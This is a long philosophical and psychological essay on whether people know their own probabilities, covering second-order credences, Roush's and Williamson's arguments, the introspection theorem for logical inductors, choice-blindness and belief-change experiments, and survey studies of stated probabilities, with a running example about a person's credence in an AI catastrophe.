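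Leonard Savage, a statistician who helped to found modern Bayesian theory, granted that people feel surer of some of their probabilities than of others. According to Kyburg (1987), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, Savage thought this feeling useful only when someone finds that their probabilities are incoherent and has to decide which to change. He also argued that second-order probabilities collapse into ordinary ones. Suppose Nadia thinks the right probability for a catastrophe is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. Then

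0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10

and she should bet exactly like someone who simply gives it 10%. Kyburg accepts this and concludes that second-order probabilities add nothing that an ordinary probability distribution over both questions can't represent.

Brian Skyrms and Hugh Mellor argued that second-order probabilities capture psychological facts that first-order ones leave out, such as how readily a person would change their mind. Pearl thinks ordinary probability theory can already represent this. He compares a normal coin with one from a dishonest gambler's basement, which is 80% likely to be fair, 10% likely to land heads 60% of the time, and 10% likely to land heads 40% of the time. The probability of heads is 0.5 for both coins, but discovering how the gambler had tampered with the second coin would change its probability to 0.6 or 0.4. For Pearl, being unsure of a probability means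 expecting that likely discoveries of this kind would change it.

Many people who say "10%, but I'm not confident in that number" probably mean what Pearl describes. They expect that one good argument could move them to 3% or 30%. They can expect this and still know exactly how confident they are now.

Savage's collapse argument shows that a person's uncertainty about their present credence makes no difference to how they should bet on the catastrophe, but it doesn't show that such uncertainty is impossible. Roush (2016) points out in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* that the claim that someone has a certain credence is a claim about the world, and they can be more or less confident of it, as of any other. Pearl similarly treats "the probability of A is *p*" as the report of a mental event.

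Skyrms also suggested how a second-order credence could show up in behaviour. Someone first bets a small sum on how they would bet on rain, and then bets a much larger sum on rain itself. The small bet reveals what they think their credence in rain is. The large bet is evidence of their actual credence, because it wouldn't pay to distort a large bet to win a small one.

### The sure-loss argument

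Many philosophers hold that a *rational* person would never be unsure of their credences. Roush divides this requirement into two conditions. Here, P(q) = *x* means that the person's credence in q is *x*.

- Confidence: for a credence *x* that the person has in q, P(P(q) = *x*) is either 1 or 0. They are certain that their credence is *x* or certain that it isn't.
- Accuracy: if P(P(q) = *x*) = 1, then P(q) = *x*. When they are certain what their credence is, they are right.

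Roush calls the combination Self-Transparency, but it has nothing to do with the method of learning what one believes by considering the world.

The usual argument that rational people know their own credences comes from a 1973 paper by Soshichi Uchii. Suppose Nadia's credence in rain is 0.3, but she is only 80% sure that it is. She will think 80 cents a fair price, whether she is buying or selling, for a ticket that pays $1 if her credence in rain is 0.3. If a bookmaker buys one from her at that price, she loses 20 cents, because her credence is 0.3 and she has to pay out $1. If she is instead certain that her credence is 0.3 when it is really 0.5, she will pay $1 for a ticket that is worth nothing. Either way, her actual credences guarantee that she loses money, which probability theorists treat as a sign of irrationality.

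Roush replies that Nadia's loss isn't guaranteed in the relevant sense. If a covered coin has landed heads and Nadia is only 80% sure of that, a bookmaker who has peeked can take 20 cents from her in the same way. This shows that she lacks information, not that she is irrational. A sure loss has to be a loss however things turn out, and for all Nadia knows, the coin landed tails. Likewise, for all she knows, her credence in rain isn't 0.3. Uchii's argument treats her credence as fixed while she is betting on what it is, and so assumes that a rational person couldn't be in doubt about it.

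I find this reply hard to fault, since whether someone has a credence of 0.3 is as contingent as whether a coin lands heads.

### A rule for people who may be wrong about themselves

A less direct argument for Accuracy starts from a principle that the philosopher David Christensen calls Self-Respect:

P(q | P(q) = *x*) = *x*

The bar means "given that". Nadia's credence in rain, given that her credence in rain is 0.3, should be 0.3. If she is also certain that her credence is 0.3, then it is 0.3, as Accuracy requires.

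Suppose Nadia violates Self-Respect. She is 50% sure that her credence in rain is 0.3, but given that it is, her credence in rain is 0.5. A bookmaker can then offer her these deals:

- She pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, with a refund if her credence isn't 0.3.
- She pays 5 cents for a ticket worth 10 cents if her credence is 0.3.
- If her credence is 0.3, she also sells the bookmaker a $1 rain ticket for 30 cents.

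If her credence is 0.3, she loses 20 cents on the two rain tickets whatever the weather and gains 5 cents on the other one, for a net loss of 15 cents. If her credence is not 0.3, she gets her refund and loses 5 cents.

Roush objects that the trouble comes from having two prices for the same ticket, and that Self-Respect isn't the only way to avoid this. She proposes a principle called No Gratuitous Interference:

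P(q | P(q) = *x*) = P(q)

The idea behind Roush's principle is that merely having a credence in rain is no reason to have that credence. Suppose Nadia's credence in rain is 0.5, but she is certain that her credence is 0.3. If she followed Self-Respect, she would be incoherent. If she follows Roush's principle, her credence in rain stays at 0.5 when she considers what she thinks it is. She is badly wrong about her own credence, but Roush argues that no set of bets guarantees her a loss.

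A critic could dispute this last step. Nadia's actual price for the conditional ticket is 50 cents. The ticket counts only if her credence is 0.3, in which case she would sell the same ticket for 30 cents. Roush assumes that her price for the conditional ticket would then have been 30 cents too. But in answering Uchii, Roush says that the odds a person actually uses for a bet should stay fixed when we work out the bet's possible outcomes. Her answer to Uchii therefore looks more secure than her defence of the new principle.

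The principle is also limited to cases where Nadia has no other views about probability that make her credence relevant to whether it will rain. If she thinks her hunches about the weather are usually good, then having one is evidence, and Roush has other rules for such cases. This limit excludes a lot, since most people think their opinions have *some* connection with the truth. But Self-Respect has trouble with these cases too. For example, the doctor who hasn't slept should presumably think an embolism is less likely than her own credence suggests.

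### Small changes in confidence

Timothy Williamson's anti-luminosity argument, from *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), implies a limit on self-knowledge and doesn't rely on betting. A condition is luminous if anyone who is in it can know that they are. Williamson's example is a person who feels cold at dawn and warms up so gradually that they can't notice the change from one moment to the next. A similar argument applies to confidence.

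Suppose Nadia spends a day reading about AI, and her credence in a catastrophe rises from 5% to 50% in 4,500 steps of 0.01 percentage points. She keeps asking herself whether her credence is below 20%.

1. Suppose that whenever her credence is below 20%, she knows that it is.
2. If she knows at one step that it is below 20%, it is still below 20% at the next. Otherwise she would make almost the same judgement a moment later, with almost the same confidence, and be wrong. A judgement that comes so close to error isn't knowledge.
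3. Her credence starts at 5%, so she knows that it is below 20%, so it is still below 20% at the next step, and so on for all 4,500 steps.
4. So her credence is below 20% at the end of the day. But by then it is 50%.

Williamson keeps the second premise and rejects the first, so at some point Nadia's credence is below 20% and she can't know it. A constitutivist like Shoemaker could reply that having a credence below 20% partly consists in believing that one has it, so the belief might stop exactly when it would become false.

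Even if the argument succeeds, the limit is modest. Nadia may be unable to tell that her credence is below 20% when it is 19.99%, but she could still know that it is below 25%. The argument can't explain why people outside casinos can often say only that their confidence is "fairly low".

### A reasoner that learns its own probabilities

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California proved a more exact result about an artificial reasoner. They wanted to know how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Their algorithm gives every sentence of a formal language a probability and revises these probabilities each day.

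*Logical Induction* treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.7 is a price of 70 cents. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and limited losses could make unlimited profits over time by trading at its prices. This requirement is weaker than ruling out every sure loss, and a computer can meet it.

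Because the reasoner is itself a computer program, the formal language contains sentences about its probabilities. Let Pₙ(φₙ) be the probability it gives on day *n* to the sentence φₙ, where a computer can write out the list of sentences efficiently. Choose a lower bound aₙ and an upper bound bₙ for each day, which may depend on the reasoner's prices, and a margin δₙ that shrinks towards 0. The introspection theorem states that there is then an error εₙ, also shrinking towards 0, such that on every day:

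- if aₙ + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the range from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ

For example, the bounds might be 0.1 and 0.2 and the margin 0.01, on a day late enough for the error to be tiny. If the reasoner's probability for a sentence is 0.15, the reasoner is almost certain that this probability is between 0.1 and 0.2. If the probability is 0.25, the reasoner is almost certain that it isn't. If the probability is 0.195, which is within 0.01 of a bound, the theorem guarantees nothing. Since the margins shrink, the reasoner eventually knows its probabilities to within any tolerance fixed in advance.

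A zero margin would mean that the reasoner always knew its own probabilities exactly. The self-referential sentence "The reasoner's probability for this sentence today is below 0.8" shows why this is impossible.

- If its probability for the sentence were below 0.8, the sentence would be true. The reasoner would know this and give it a probability close to 1, which isn't below 0.8.
- If its probability were 0.8 or more, the sentence would be false. The reasoner would know this and give it a probability close to 0, which is below 0.8.

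Exact self-knowledge is impossible for an agent considering a sentence that is true if and only if the agent's credence in it is below 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's probabilities for such sentences converge to 0.8. The probabilities get so close that no efficient trader can tell which side of 0.8 they are on, so 80% is a reasonable price for a bet that they are just below it. They compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how confident you are that, at 10am tomorrow, you will be less than 80% confident of this very claim. If you become sure that you will be, your confidence rises above 80% and the claim starts to look false. If you become sure that you won't be, your confidence falls and the claim starts to look true.

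Whether AI causes a catastrophe doesn't depend in this way on Nadia's exact credence, so she doesn't face this particular obstacle.

### From ideal agents to people

Even a successful sure-loss argument would show only that people *ought* to know their credences. Savage accepted this as a norm but thought that people's reports of how they would bet can differ from how they are disposed to bet. Roush has met philosophers who find this baffling because they think anyone who announces odds must know their own odds. But announcing odds can mean either offering to take bets or reporting how one would bet, and a report can be wrong. When Nadia says "10%" in a survey, she is only reporting how she would bet.

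The introspection theorem establishes that a reasoner can come to know its own probabilities by learning, without a separate inner sense that detects them. But it doesn't show that people know their credences either. It concerns the long run over an endless list of sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the reasoner will be right about itself for any particular sentence on any particular day. They also call their algorithm impractical. Nadia has a single question about AI and perhaps a few minutes to answer it, and she can't write down the procedure that produces her credences, as a programmer could for the algorithm.

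Dorst compares idealised models of rational opinion to the frictionless planes of physics, and uses them as simplified pictures of how ordinary people should think. Another result about logical inductors, useful in the same way, is that their present probabilities come to match what they expect their later probabilities to be, on average. If Nadia says "10%" but expects that her credence would be about 30% after a week of careful thought, either she has misreported her current credence or it doesn't match her own expectations.

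Roush uses probability theory to decide what to do when one can't be sure of one's own mind. Her example is a person choosing between job candidates who may, without knowing it, have some credence that women are less competent. If they are unsure whether they have this bias, they hide the names on the applications, which costs a little effort but prevents any bias from affecting the choice. Roush assigns illustrative values to the quality of the choice and to being right or wrong about oneself. Added together, they come to:

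| | Certain of being unbiased | Unsure, so hides the names |
|---|---|---|
| Actually unbiased | 4 | 1 |
| Actually biased | −3 | 3 |

On these numbers, hiding the names is better whenever the probability of bias is more than one in three, and it always avoids the worst outcome. Similarly, if Nadia can't tell whether her credence in a catastrophe is nearer 3% or 20%, she could look for an amount to donate that she would not much regret in either case.

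## Experiments on how well people know their own attitudes

Roush's advice to hide the names on job applications is meant for people who may have a bias without knowing it. Psychologists have run many experiments on how often people are wrong about their own minds, but most of them studied attitudes, such as liking someone or supporting a policy. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, define a belief as a view about whether something is true, whereas an attitude also involves how a person feels about it or whether they want it to be true. On this definition a credence is closer to a belief than to an attitude, and almost none of the experiments measured credences.

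Nadia might say that she is worried about AI, that an article about cyberattacks made her worried, and that she has felt this way for two years. These are claims about an attitude, its cause and its history, and she could easily be right about one and wrong about the others. Discussions of introspection often use evidence about one kind of claim to draw conclusions about another.

### What caused a judgement

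The most famous evidence against introspection is about the causes of people's judgements and choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes that produce them. On their view, people who explain why they did something are usually applying a theory about what would make anyone do it.

In one of their studies, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

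People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Of the students who read the description, 86% said it had increased the emotional impact, but the students who didn't read it found the passage just as moving.

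Another study used a task closer to estimating a probability. Sixty students guessed how people at their university had behaved, on average, in three experiments. Some of them first learned how one randomly chosen person had behaved. This example strongly affected the guesses about some experiments and had no effect on others, but the students reported relying on it moderately for every experiment. If a colleague tells Nadia "30%" before she gives her own number, she may be no better than the students at telling whether it influenced her.

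Nisbett and Nancy Bellows then compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. Different versions included or left out five details, such as her good looks, her excellent academic record and the coffee she spilled over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant in four ways and said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect their own judgement. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

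| Rating | Women's reports and the actual effects | Women's reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups used the same popular theories, which happened to be right about intelligence. They propose that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's, which amounts to a test of privileged access. The women's reports were no more accurate than the observers'.

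However, each correlation compares group averages for only five details, so it can't show whether a particular woman who cared unusually much about academic success knew that she did. A similar problem affects a study in which 81 men memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon". Memorising the pairs doubled, from 10% to 20%, how often the men later gave certain answers, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Hardly anyone mentioned the word pairs when explaining an answer. But about half of the men who said "Tide" would presumably have said it anyway, so those who explained that their mother used it may well have been right.

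Nisbett and Wilson say that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although most of their own predictions about what would influence people failed too. They accept that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and that their studies don't show that people could never be accurate.

People can be wrong about what caused an attitude and still know that they hold it. Nisbett and Wilson quote the psychologist George Miller, who wrote that what appears in consciousness is "the result of thinking, not the process of thinking". A shopper may not know why she prefers the stockings on the right, but still know that she prefers them.

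Part of Nisbett and Wilson's review does question whether people know their attitudes. In one experiment, Philip Zimbardo and colleagues persuaded people to accept a second round of electric shocks, giving some a good reason and others a poor one. Those given the poor reason learned faster during the second round and had weaker bodily reactions, as if they had decided the shocks weren't so bad, but they didn't report significantly less pain. Most of the similar studies that Nisbett and Wilson found also showed an effect on behaviour but none on what people said. People may have changed their evaluation of the shocks without knowing it. It is also possible that their evaluation never changed, and that the poor reason affected their behaviour in some other way.

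Nisbett and Wilson's article divided psychologists. In *The debate over the validity of verbal reports*, Hurlburt (1990) treated their dispute with two critics, Ericsson and Simon, as typical of how polarised opinion on introspection had become. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called the article's legacy mixed, because it was perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness studies but nobody was running a programme of experiments that continued it. They tried to start one with their work on what they call choice blindness.

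### Defending an answer one never gave

In a choice blindness experiment, researchers secretly change a person's answer and then ask them to explain it. In the first, in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes showed them the other face as if they had picked it. Many didn't notice and explained why they had preferred it. They were confabulating, which means sincerely giving a false account of one's own attitudes or reasons. This method avoids a weakness of the detergent study, because nobody can be right about why they made a choice they didn't make.

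Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the method to moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some people rated general principles, and others rated controversies then in the Swedish news. One statement was that governments ought to forbid large-scale email surveillance intended to fight crime and terrorism. When people turned back to the first page, a strip of paper carrying some of the statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing altered versions underneath. "Forbid" had become "permit", but the person's rating was the same, so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now appeared to support it.

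The researchers asked people to read three of the answers aloud and explain them. The researchers had reversed two of the three statements. People corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed controversies, usually by saying that they must have misread the statement. The researchers counted a reversal as corrected even if the person only said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Still, 69% of people accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers then read transcripts of the explanations. According to their unanimous ratings, 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

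People noticed reversals of more extreme answers more often, but they still missed about a third of the reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9. People who described their moral opinions as generally strong were no better at noticing than anyone else.

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used a similar trick shortly before the 2010 Swedish election. People marked their views on 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, such as petrol tax and income tax. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in another sheet that favoured the other coalition and stuck it over the original. This changed an average of nearly seven answers per person. People corrected only 22% of the changed answers they had to explain, and 92% endorsed a summary score that put them on the wrong side.

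Many then changed how they intended to vote. The paper reports that 48% of these people were willing to consider switching coalitions, but that figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. About 10% switched sides completely and another 19% became undecided. In a comparison group whose answers nobody had altered, voting intentions hardly changed.

An independent team in Argentina replicated the blindness but not the effect on votes. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), trained magicians questioned 56 people in Buenos Aires before a presidential election, and about 3,100 people then finished an online version. In person, people noticed 40% of the changed answers, but nobody switched to the other candidate. Online, 5% of those with changed answers switched, compared with 3.9% of those without, a difference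 that could easily be chance. When asked why they hadn't switched, the people in Buenos Aires mostly mentioned strong feelings against the other party or said the questions had missed what they really cared about.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, studied how false feedback about people's opinions affects the opinions they report later. Their participants, mostly students, marked their opinions on a tablet, and the software moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only read out the answers, and the other half also explained them. They all rated the same issues again a few minutes later and about a week after that.

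The share of altered answers that people corrected was fairly similar across these experiments, apart from the Swedish election study.

| Experiment | People with altered answers | Altered answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, moral opinions | 160 | 44% of principles, 50% of controversies |
| Hall and colleagues, election issues | 113 | 22% |
| Rieznik and colleagues, in person | 56 | 40% |
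| Rieznik and colleagues, online | about 2,500 | 45% |
| Strandberg and colleagues, first experiment | 140 | 48% |
| Strandberg and colleagues, second experiment | 232 | 50% |

In the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, people who accepted an altered answer then gave ratings closer to it. A few minutes later, their ratings had shifted by about 20 points on a 100-point scale if they had only read the answer out, and by about 30 if they had also explained it. Around 70% of these ratings were now on the opposite side of the scale from the original, and 41% to 47% still were a week later. For unaltered answers, never more than 17% of ratings had switched sides.

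So the explanations had an effect, even though they explained something that hadn't happened. Someone whose friend misremembers their credence as 30%, when it is lower, might end up with a higher credence after defending that number.

### Losing track of a change of mind

Accepting a false answer is partly a failure of memory. Other experiments have tested directly whether people remember what they used to think and notice when their views change.

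In a 1973 study by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, high school students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing (transporting children to different schools to achieve racial integration). One or two weeks later, the researchers put students who agreed about busing into groups of three. To each group they added a fourth student, secretly working for them, who argued persistently for the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing now opposed it, and those who had opposed it became much more moderate.

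The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and reminded them that their answers could be checked. Students who hadn't taken part in a discussion remembered accurately. But the former supporters recalled having opposed busing all along, and on average they recalled stronger opposition than the original opponents did. No student said the discussion had changed their mind.

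Wolfe and Williams tested whether the same thing happens with beliefs. In their first experiment, 128 students said early in the semester whether they believed spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Between 7 and 11 weeks later, they read an article that argued either for or against its effectiveness. They then reported their current belief and tried to recall their earlier one.

In Wolfe and Williams's study of beliefs about spanking, students who read an article that contradicted their view were more likely to change it. They tended to misremember their earlier belief as closer to their current one, and the size of the change accounted for the difference in accuracy between them and the other readers. *We're surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change* (Jarrett, 2017) concludes that people tend to underestimate how much a convincing article has swayed them. This may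 be less true of beliefs that people care about. Wolfe and Williams chose spanking partly because few of the students had children, so the students probably weren't committed to a view.

Wolfe and Williams also describe a theory by the psychologist Michael Ross that would explain these errors. In Ross's account, people work out what they used to think by starting from what they think now and asking whether they are likely to have changed. They usually assume that their opinions are stable, so they conclude that they have always thought what they think now. If Ross is right, these errors are not evidence that people don't know their present attitudes, and his explanation requires that they know them fairly well.

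Nadia should therefore be cautious about saying that she has been "at about 10% for years". If she wants to know what she thought in 2023, an old message would be better evidence than her memory.

### Evidence of accurate self-knowledge

The Implicit Association Test once seemed to be good evidence that people don't know some of their own attitudes. It measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures when, for example, pleasant words share a key with pictures of a particular social group. The results often differ from the same people's answers on questionnaires, and many researchers took this to mean that the test detects attitudes people are unaware of.

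Adam Hahn and colleagues tested this more directly in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2014). They asked people to predict their own results for five social groups before taking the test, and the predictions were fairly accurate. Questionnaires had probably measured the opinions people endorse instead, since someone who notices a flash of unease about a group but rejects it may not mention it when asked for their opinion. One of the paper's studies suggested that people weren't just predicting how anyone would score. In 2023, Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi confirmed in larger studies that people can predict their results fairly well.

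These predictions are about an attitude itself, or at least an automatic reaction, so they are better evidence on that question than the findings about stockings. But a person can predict well just by knowing which of the five groups they react to most and least favourably, which requires knowing the order of their reactions but not the distances between them.

People are also more accurate about the causes of their choices than the stocking study suggests. In recent work, Adam Morris, Molly Crockett and colleagues asked people how much weight they gave to the features of the options they were choosing between. The answers substantially matched the weights implied by people's actual choices. Because this method compares each person's report with that person's own choices, it can detect individual differences that the group averages in the study of job applicants would hide.

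Older studies of this kind gave more mixed results. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a review of studies in which clinical psychologists diagnosed patients and stockbrokers assessed shares. The review found that the weights these experts reported differed seriously from the ones they used, but almost every study found some match. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that the experts were just remembering rules from their training. That is less plausible for ordinary choices, which nobody trains for, though people might still work out their weights from a general idea of what they like.

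In *"I must have been confused." Thinking about thinking in refugee status decision-making*, Hynie, O'Hagan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 papers, published from 2016 onwards, on people's insight into their own thinking. They wanted to know whether officials who decide asylum claims are right to suspect someone who can't explain their own memory lapses or decisions. They found that people are rarely completely unaware of how they make decisions, but that their understanding is often incomplete or wrong. The review maps the research without assessing the quality of each study, so we can't tell from it how large the errors usually are.

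### What confabulation shows

Carruthers regards confabulation as important evidence for his theory that people know their own attitudes by interpreting themselves. People who confabulate are sincere, and they can't tell that they aren't just reporting what they think. If they also had a more direct way of knowing their attitudes, one might expect them to notice whether they were using it. The simpler explanation seems to be that people always interpret themselves, and are usually right because their evidence is usually good.

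*Depolarizing American voters*, a 2020 choice blindness study, used false feedback to make people in the United States see themselves as more open to rival candidates. The paper also suggests that participants look at their survey answers and infer the reasons behind them.

Critics reply that people can have good access to their attitudes in ordinary life and still be fooled by a trick. If someone forged an entry in your diary describing a lunch with an old friend last March, you might well believe it, and even start to remember the restaurant. It wouldn't follow that you normally find out whom you had lunch with by reading your diary.

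This is a good reply as far as memory is concerned. If a sheet in your own handwriting shows that you ticked "agree", it is reasonable to trust it over a vague recollection. But participants in the moral survey also read out a statement they had rejected minutes earlier and argued for it, when they could presumably have considered what they thought of it. Hall and colleagues point out that if people had gut feelings about these questions, the reversed statements should have felt wrong.

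Rieznik and colleagues altered some of the answers given by online participants in Argentina, then asked them to rate their confidence in each answer. When people didn't ask to change an altered answer, their average confidence in it was 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for genuine answers that were about equally moderate. The researchers call this unconscious detection. The difference is small, but it suggests that people who hadn't knowingly noticed anything were still affected by some trace of their original opinion, or of having given it.

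Another reply is that people accept a false answer when their original attitude was weak, or when they had only just formed it to fill in the survey. The two experiments by Strandberg and colleagues give this some support. People's initial confidence averaged 56 and 58 out of 100 for the answers whose reversal they accepted, compared with 70 and 77 for those they corrected.

But weakness can't explain everything. A third of the reversals of the most extreme moral ratings went unnoticed. Hall and colleagues also consider saying that an opinion isn't real if its owner will defend the opposite a few minutes later. They are reluctant to accept this because it would mean that about half of Swedes had no real opinion on the most prominent moral issues in the news. In the later experiments, ratings that nobody altered also stayed much the same for a week, which is hard to square with the idea that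 people were making up their answers each time. (They may have remembered some of them.)

A third possibility is that people had real attitudes but also knew good arguments on both sides. Someone can oppose email surveillance overall and still easily explain why a government might need it. When the altered survey asked for arguments on one side, such people could give them sincerely. Their attitude would resemble Holton's partial belief, in which a person takes both possibilities seriously.

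Many people who explained a false answer later gave ratings on the same side of the scale as that answer. If arguing for the answer had changed their minds, those ratings correctly reported their new attitudes, even though they were wrong about what they had thought before and why. Moran could say that they had considered reasons and made up their minds. Gertler's worry about timing also applies, since the request for an explanation may have created the attitude they later reported.

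Carruthers's conclusion therefore seems too strong. These experiments show that people sometimes interpret their own answers and can't tell that they are doing so, but not that people always do this. Accurate reports don't refute Carruthers either, because someone who interprets themselves from good evidence will usually be right.

### From attitudes to credences

Some of these experiments asked people how confident they were in an opinion, rather than how likely they thought an event was. When a student in one of the Swedish experiments said she was 80% certain of her view on free homework help, she was describing how settled her opinion was. Wolfe and Williams came closest to measuring a credence. Their students rated a claim on a nine-point scale from "completely disbelieve" to "completely believe", but they weren't asked for a probability, and the experiments tested only whether they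 could remember their earlier rating.

The results about how well people know the causes of their attitudes probably carry over best to credences. Popular theories about why people judge as they do should be just as tempting when the judgement is a probability. Nadia might correctly report that her credence is about 10% but be wrong about why. She may credit a technical argument when she was swayed by the first number she heard.

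Results about attitudes themselves are harder to apply to credences. Many attitudes come with feelings, which may help people recognise them. But Nadia's fear of an AI catastrophe could mislead her about how likely she thinks one is, because her fear also depends on how bad it would be.

Choice blindness experiments mostly test whether people notice that an answer has been moved to the opposite side of the scale. In their election study, Hall and colleagues moved answers by an average of 36 points on a 100-point scale, from agreement to disagreement or the reverse, and participants left most of the changes uncorrected. People who overlooked changes that large probably couldn't reliably feel the difference between a credence of 10% and one of 20%, which are both on the "unlikely" side.

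A similar experiment with probabilities would have to account for memory, because a number is easier to remember than a mark on a line. If Nadia wrote "10%" and a researcher showed her "30%" a minute later, she would probably object, but perhaps only because she remembered what she had written. The researcher would have to wait until she had forgotten the number, and then see whether 30% still looked wrong to her.

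## Experiments on the probabilities people state

Without running that experiment, one can still look at how people answer ordinary questions about probability. Economists and psychologists have asked many thousands of people for the chance that they will develop dementia, that the stock market will fall or that a candidate will win an election. If people read off a number already in their heads, the layout of the questionnaire shouldn't matter much, and anyone asked twice should give nearly the same answer.

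### Fifty-fifty

When surveys ask for the probability of something fairly unlikely, such as dying from breast cancer, and let people write any number from 0 to 100, more people write 50 than seems plausible. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined this excess of 50s in two studies and found that it disappeared when people chose from a scale with the possible answers printed on it. They concluded that some people write 50 because they have the phrase "fifty-fifty" in mind, which can mean "I have no idea".

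People who say 50% because they have no idea can badly distort an average, even if they are a minority. If 80 people out of 100 say 5% and the other 20 say 50%, the average is 14%. In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) therefore looked for ways to redistribute the extra 50% answers among the other numbers.

Someone who has no idea whether something will happen can still be right to report 50%. Ida has no idea which way her coin will land, and she is 50% confident of heads. But someone with a credence of 0.5 in dying from breast cancer would expect it as much as heads on a coin toss, and presumably few of the people who write 50 are that worried. They give a different number when they answer on a printed scale. The scale may help them express a low credence they already had, or it may prompt them to make up a more sensible number.

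### When people may give a range

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, analysed answers from 1,255 Americans aged 50 and over who didn't have dementia. The survey first asked for the percent chance that they would develop dementia. People who gave a number then had to say whether it was exact or whether they were rounding or approximating. Those who said they had rounded or approximated could then give either an unrounded number or, if they were "uncertain about the chances", a range. The table shows people's answers, including separate columns for those who first answered 0 or 50.

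| | Everyone (1,255) | First said 0 (206) | First said 50 (233) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called their number exact | 35% | 73% | 28% |
| Had rounded, then gave a single number | 14% | 8% | 24% |
| Gave a range | 47% | 16% | 48% |
| Unclear | 4% | 3% | 1% |

Nearly half of the respondents gave a range. The median range was 20 points wide, and at least one in ten was 80 points wide or more. An ordinary survey would have recorded a single number for most of these people, with no sign that they would have given a range. More educated people were more likely to give a range, and a measure of cognitive ability made no significant difference, so the ranges don't seem to come from confusion.

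In this survey, people who had said 50 were about as likely as everyone else to give a range, and their ranges were no wider. Giustinelli and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that 50 signals ignorance. The two findings may be compatible. Dementia is common enough in old age for 50% to be a reasonable guess, so most of the people who said 50 could have meant it as an estimate. The risk of dying from breast cancer is so far from 50% that many of the people who say 50% probably aren't estimating anything.

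Almost three quarters of the people who said 0 insisted that it was exact. It seems likely that many of them had settled the question, in Holton's sense, and used 0 to mean "I don't expect to develop dementia" rather than, literally, "I am certain I never will". If so, they were reporting a full belief on a scale meant for credences.

The ranges are harder to interpret. Giustinelli and colleagues assume that the second answer gives a person's true expectation, so they count everyone who gave a range as having an imprecise probability. But as with Nadia's "5 to 30%", someone with an exact credence might also give a range, because they can sense it only roughly or are unsure of the objective chance. The survey offered a range to people who were "uncertain about the chances", so some of the 80-point ranges could reflect uncertainty about the objective chance.

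One result suggests that the ranges don't come only from imprecise introspection. The survey also asked people how likely they were to buy insurance for long-term care, or to enter a nursing home. Far fewer gave imprecise probabilities when asked to suppose they knew whether they would develop dementia. Supposing something about your health shouldn't make you better at introspecting your credences, but it could easily make the credences more definite, or remove a doubt about the chances.

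People also choose how much to round their answers. In Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari's *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, which uses several years of the same survey, about half the respondents rounded less near 0 and 100 than in the middle. Only about 5% did the opposite. Nadia's "10%" might therefore be less rounded than a neighbour's "50%". But the difference between 1% and 5% usually matters more than the one between 51% and 55%, so people have a reason to round less near the ends whether or not they can feel the difference.

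### How sure people are of their own numbers

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, gave 500 people online a series of problems that have a correct answer. In one such problem, a computer picks bag A with a probability of 30% and otherwise picks bag B. Bag A holds 75 red balls and 25 blue ones, and bag B holds 25 red and 75 blue. The computer draws a ball from the bag it picked, and the ball is red. The probability that it picked bag A is

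(0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25) ≈ 0.56

After each answer, people said how certain they were that the "optimal guess", the one that follows from the laws of probability, was within one percentage point of their own. They had some doubt about 93% of their answers.

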